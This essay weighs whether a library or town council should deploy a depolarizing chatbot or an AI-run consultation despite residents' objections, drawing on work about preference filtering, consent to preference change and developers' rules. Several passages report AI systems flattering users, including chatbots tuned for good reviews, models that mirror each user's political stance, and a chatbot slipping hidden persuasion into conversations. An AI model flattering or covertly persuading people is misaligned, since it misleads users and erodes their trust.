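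The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, sets out some of Huq's reasons. Officials often act without explaining themselves, as when police stop someone in the street. A hurried official who ranks people can also be more humiliating than a machine that does not judge them. Coglianese adds that people who have used eBay's automated dispute-resolution tool are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

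Huq also suggests that today's wish for human contact may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" that our children will not share. This is his weakest point, because people also get used to bad arrangements, so future acceptance would not show that they were wrong to object. Job seekers in the hiring experiment also valued a human decision too highly for this to be only a matter of taste, though strong demand for human decisions does not create a right to them.

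Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is also critical, though he starts from existing law. He concludes that the European right has failed to achieve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity. He calls for legal mechanisms that give people more agency, and a human in the loop would be only one of them.

The library's chatbot makes no decisions about people, so a right to a human decision does not apply. A broader right to human contact in civic life would oblige the library to offer something like an evening discussion with a facilitator. That right would not let objectors stop their neighbors from using the chatbot, because it protects only the person who claims it.

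### Leaving some preferences out of the count

Utilitarians hold that policy should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, which becomes awkward when the preferences are cruel or confused. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) proposes "input filters," which keep some preferences out of the calculation. Constitutional rights usually work as output filters, which block certain results after every preference has been counted. Goodin gives five grounds for filtering, and the table applies them to possible opponents of the chatbot.

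| Ground for leaving a preference out | Library objector it might cover |
|---|---|
| It does not reflect what the person wants, for instance because she lacks information | Someone who wrongly believes that the library passes conversations to the police |
| People agree to stop meddling if others do the same | Someone who would ban the chatbot but expects tolerance for her church's discussion group |
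| The person wishes she did not have it | Someone ashamed of how much she hates the other party |
| It conflicts with something more central that she wants | Someone who wants peaceful family dinners but rejects anything that might bring them about |
| Counting preferences rests on sympathy for people, which cannot support a wish to hurt them | Someone who wants the other side to stay despised |

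Goodin's filter only excludes demands from consideration and forces nobody to do anything. He also expects people to filter their own demands, because in public debate they tend to offer reasons that concern everyone and keep selfish ones to themselves. The library might therefore learn more from a public meeting than from an anonymous poll.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude "external" preferences, which concern what other people get, such as the wish of a resident who would never use the chatbot that nobody else have it. He called counting them "double counting," because a person's chances would then depend on how much others respect her way of life as well as on what those others need for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these preferences undercounts the people who hold them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews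 the dispute.

Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, but his conclusion is close to Dworkin's. He says a utilitarian who counts external preferences becomes partly a pollster, carrying out theories because they are popular even though she believes they are false.

A developer who filters objections can call almost any of them mistaken. Being better informed does not reliably reduce opposition either, since people who know more about AI are often less open to using it. Excluding every external preference, meaning a preference about other people, would also go too far. A resident who fears that her neighbors will stop talking to one another is expressing such a preference, and a democracy needs that kind of concern. At most, the library could set aside objections that rest on a false belief it has publicly corrected, or on a wish that the other side stay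 despised.

### The people the tool would help

The interests of the chatbot's likely users also matter. A man who has not spoken to his sister since the last election might welcome a way to calm down before he calls her, and his neighbors lose little if he uses it. The economist Amartya Sen's example of a liberal right, which Chang discusses, is the right to read a book others disapprove of, and talking to a chatbot is not very different. Some of the people with the most to gain are targets of the hostility and will never use the chatbot themselves.

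But someone who has a claim to help need not get it from a particular machine. Walter's trial on immigration suggests that a leaflet might do as much, and an evening with a facilitator might help the estranged brother more. Softening people's feelings can also disadvantage others, and those fighting an injustice may reasonably object to a tool that calms their allies.

The claim is strongest where the tool is cheap, the users chose it and they have no alternative. In the library, it outweighs the disapproval of people who would never use the chatbot, but not a well-founded worry that the chatbot does harm.

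### Approval that the tool has produced

Goodin thinks officials may sometimes override people's mistaken preferences and answer to voters afterwards. They would then be serving "what the public will eventually come to approve." This works for seat belt laws because wearing a seat belt doesn't change the values by which a driver later judges the law, whereas a tool that changes political attitudes also changes how people later judge the tool.

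Suppose the town has 1,000 adults, of whom 450 approve of the chatbot before it opens. Two hundred people try it, including 120 who already approved. If 180 of the 200 approve afterwards, total approval rises to 510, and a referendum that would have failed now passes. The majority may be right to approve, but the vote cannot show that, because a chatbot could also win a referendum by making its users angrier at the other side and grateful for what they believe it taught them.

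Counting satisfied users would be worse. Kim and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which partisans look for validation and the AI provides it. A library that tuned its chatbot for good reviews could end up with one that flatters its users.

Asking people before they use the tool avoids the circle, at least for those who say yes. People have preferences about how their preferences may change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls "preference-change preferences." Most people accept changes that come from learning and object to changes they could not have noticed. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), manipulation differs from self-development because the target has not given permission, and it can happen even to someone who knows how it works. Disclosure alone is therefore not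 enough, and the library should ask each user whether she wants to feel less hostile and whether she accepts a chatbot's help.

But her earlier judgment is not neutral, because someone who despises the other party may refuse the chatbot out of the same hostility it would reduce. Her refusal still has authority, wise or not, because the feelings are hers. The library may therefore use the chatbot on people who consent in advance, but their consent does not show that the chatbot is good for the town.

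For that, the library needs judges whose views the chatbot has not changed, such as residents who had no access to it during a trial. It could also ask users a few months later, when their warmth toward the chatbot would have faded and would affect their opinions less. Asking later becomes less useful as tools improve, because a lasting effect would still influence users' judgment.

A developer can also limit how much a tool changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a way to do this by comparing users' preferences with a baseline, an estimate of how those preferences would develop under a different policy, such as having no chatbot. The developer measures the distance from the baseline at each step and caps both the total distance over a period and the change from one step to the next. Suppose users are 1, 3 and 4 degrees warmer toward their opponents than a comparison group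 in three successive weeks. The distances add up to 8, which a cap of 10 would allow, but a limit of 1.5 degrees on weekly change would have stopped the jump from 1 to 3.

These limits are useful because people can set them before anyone uses the tool and outsiders can check them, but the limits do not settle which changes are good. Choosing the baseline is difficult because going without the tool is not neutral either for residents whose social media feeds make them angrier every week.

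### A consultation with 10,000 invitations

The library's users mostly affect themselves, but in a public consultation, one resident's choice to stay away can change the result for everyone. Suppose a council invites 10,000 residents to discuss a proposed data center, and half of them are wary of AI. Human facilitators have room for 300 people, whom the council would choose by lot so that half are wary. An AI-run process has no limit on places, but only 12% of the wary residents and 22% of the others would join, so 600 of its 1,700 participants, or 35%, would be wary.

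The political scientist James Fishkin describes the underlying conflict as a trilemma among political equality, inclusion and deliberation. Tessler and colleagues hope that AI can ease it. In this example, the human process gives every resident the same 3% chance of a seat but leaves out nearly everyone. The AI process includes more than five times as many people and four times as many wary ones. However, wary residents make up a smaller share of its participants than of the town.

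Statisticians would correct the share by weighting, counting each wary participant as 1.42 people and each of the others as 0.77 so that both groups make up half of the total. This reduces precision only slightly. The weighted answers have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, about the same as answers from 1,550 people chosen at random, compared with 5.7 points for the 300 seats.

Weighting cannot correct for differences between the wary people who came and those who did not. Suppose 40% of the wary participants support the data center and 60% of the others do, giving an unweighted result of 53% and a weighted result of 50%. If only 25% of the wary residents who stayed away support it, and the other absent residents support it at the same 60% rate, the true figure for all 10,000 is about 43%. The weighted result is off by nearly 7 points, well outside its margin of error.

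Weighting also happens after the discussion has ended, so it can't supply an argument that nobody made or change what the other participants heard. A wary resident who stayed at home is unlikely to feel that the council listened to her because it gave someone else's view a weight of 1.42. To calculate the weights, the council must also know how many of the 10,000 are wary, which means surveying people who never replied.

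The positions lead to different advice:

| Position | What the council should do |
|---|---|
| Objections are evidence | Find out why wary residents would stay away, and fix what it can before choosing |
| Legitimacy needs consent or understanding | Use the human process if the result binds the council, and the AI process only to gather ideas |
| People have a right to a human | Use either, provided that anyone who asks can give her views to a person |
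| Some preferences do not count | Correct false beliefs about the AI in the invitation, and count everyone's views on the data center in full |
| Those the tool helps have a claim | Use the AI process, which gives 1,400 more people a say |

The human process would have no seats for 4,850 wary residents, so a right to deal with a human does not clearly favor that process. A staffed phone line would serve those residents better.

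The council could also combine the two processes by running the AI one and offering the 300 human seats only to wary residents who had declined it. Of the 2,000 participants, 45% would then be wary, and the council would need 500 such seats to reach half. Even with 300, it would learn much of what weighting misses, because these are people who refused the AI. But it would have to pay for both processes and would save nothing on facilitators.

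### What developers' own rules settle

A library or council will probably build its tool on a large company's model, so that company's rules on political speech also matter. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed general persuasive writing about politics but ruled out manipulating political views by exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, its model, Claude, should give balanced information on contested questions, keep its own opinions on them to itself by default, and not manipulate people. A chatbot that softened hostility would probably be compatible with both documents if it did so openly and with the user's agreement, but it would not be if it hid its purpose.

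The two companies also differ in how they justify their rules. Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted of short rules selected from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). The current one explains broad values and relies more on the model's judgment. Both companies have asked the public for input, but each decided for itself what to accept.

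Published rules do not reveal how a system will treat a particular user. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. When the question was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system adapted its answer to the user, so their restraint on politics was a choice and not an inability. On abortion, they behaved very differently:

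| System | Answers on abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took a position that matched each user's |
| Google's Gemma | Refused to take a position for anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, without adapting to them |
| xAI's Grok | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

An earlier version of Grok had also agreed with liberals. If a library's chatbot ran on such a system, an update could change how it treated half of the library's users without notice to anybody. A depolarizing chatbot built on a system that mirrors people's opinions might confirm the views it was supposed to soften, unless the library's instructions prevented it.

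Commercial pressure offers some protection against hidden political persuasion, because the tactic may change few opinions and may drive away users who notice it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, a chatbot that slipped political arguments into conversations on other subjects barely changed users' opinions. But the objection to hidden persuasion does not depend on its success, and a company might accept losing users before an important election. The paper recommends independent audits that check whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts become more political. Such audits would serve the public better than a company's promise.

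### Five questions, in order

The conflicts between these positions shrink once developers ask the right questions in the right order.

1. **Who bears the effects?** This comes first because it determines whose objections count as more than information. If a tool affects only its users, the disapproval of others is a reason to look for harms and little else. If it affects everyone, everyone has standing to object.
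2. **Can those people decline without losing anything?** A resident who can refuse at no cost does not need a majority to protect her. Someone who must accept the AI or lose her say in a local plan has no such protection.
3. **Does the objection depend on performance?** If it does, the developer should run tests, publish the results and give the objection less weight if the tool does well. If it does not, more testing is beside the point.
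4. **Is there a human alternative that is about as good?** Where there is one, people who object on principle can use it, and the tool's supporters lose less if the town refuses. Where the alternative is nothing, opponents should have to say what they would accept giving up.
5. **Who decides?** It should not be the developer alone, or a public whose approval the tool has produced. The decision belongs to a body that answers to the people affected, and it should come before launch, with a date for review.

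The table applies these questions to the library's chatbot, the AI-run consultation and a platform that silently reorders its users' feeds to reduce hostility.

| Question | Library chatbot | AI-run consultation | Silent feed reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the effects? | Mainly its users | The whole town | Users, and others through their votes |
| Can they decline? | Yes | Only by losing their say | No, because they do not know |
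| Does the objection depend on performance? | Partly | Partly | Mostly not, because it concerns consent |
| Is there a human alternative? | Yes, a facilitated evening | Yes, but for 300 people | Not at this scale, though users could choose their own settings |
| Who decides? | The library board | The elected council | Users for themselves, and regulators for the limits |

Given these answers, the library may offer its chatbot even though 55% of the town would prefer it didn't. It should still investigate the harms those residents describe, and it should not cancel the discussion evenings to pay for the chatbot. The council should not run its consultation by AI alone, even if most residents are happy with that, because the wary half would lose influence over a decision that binds them. The platform should ask its users first. If most of them refuse, the two-degree increase in warmth it could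 have produced does not entitle it to go ahead.
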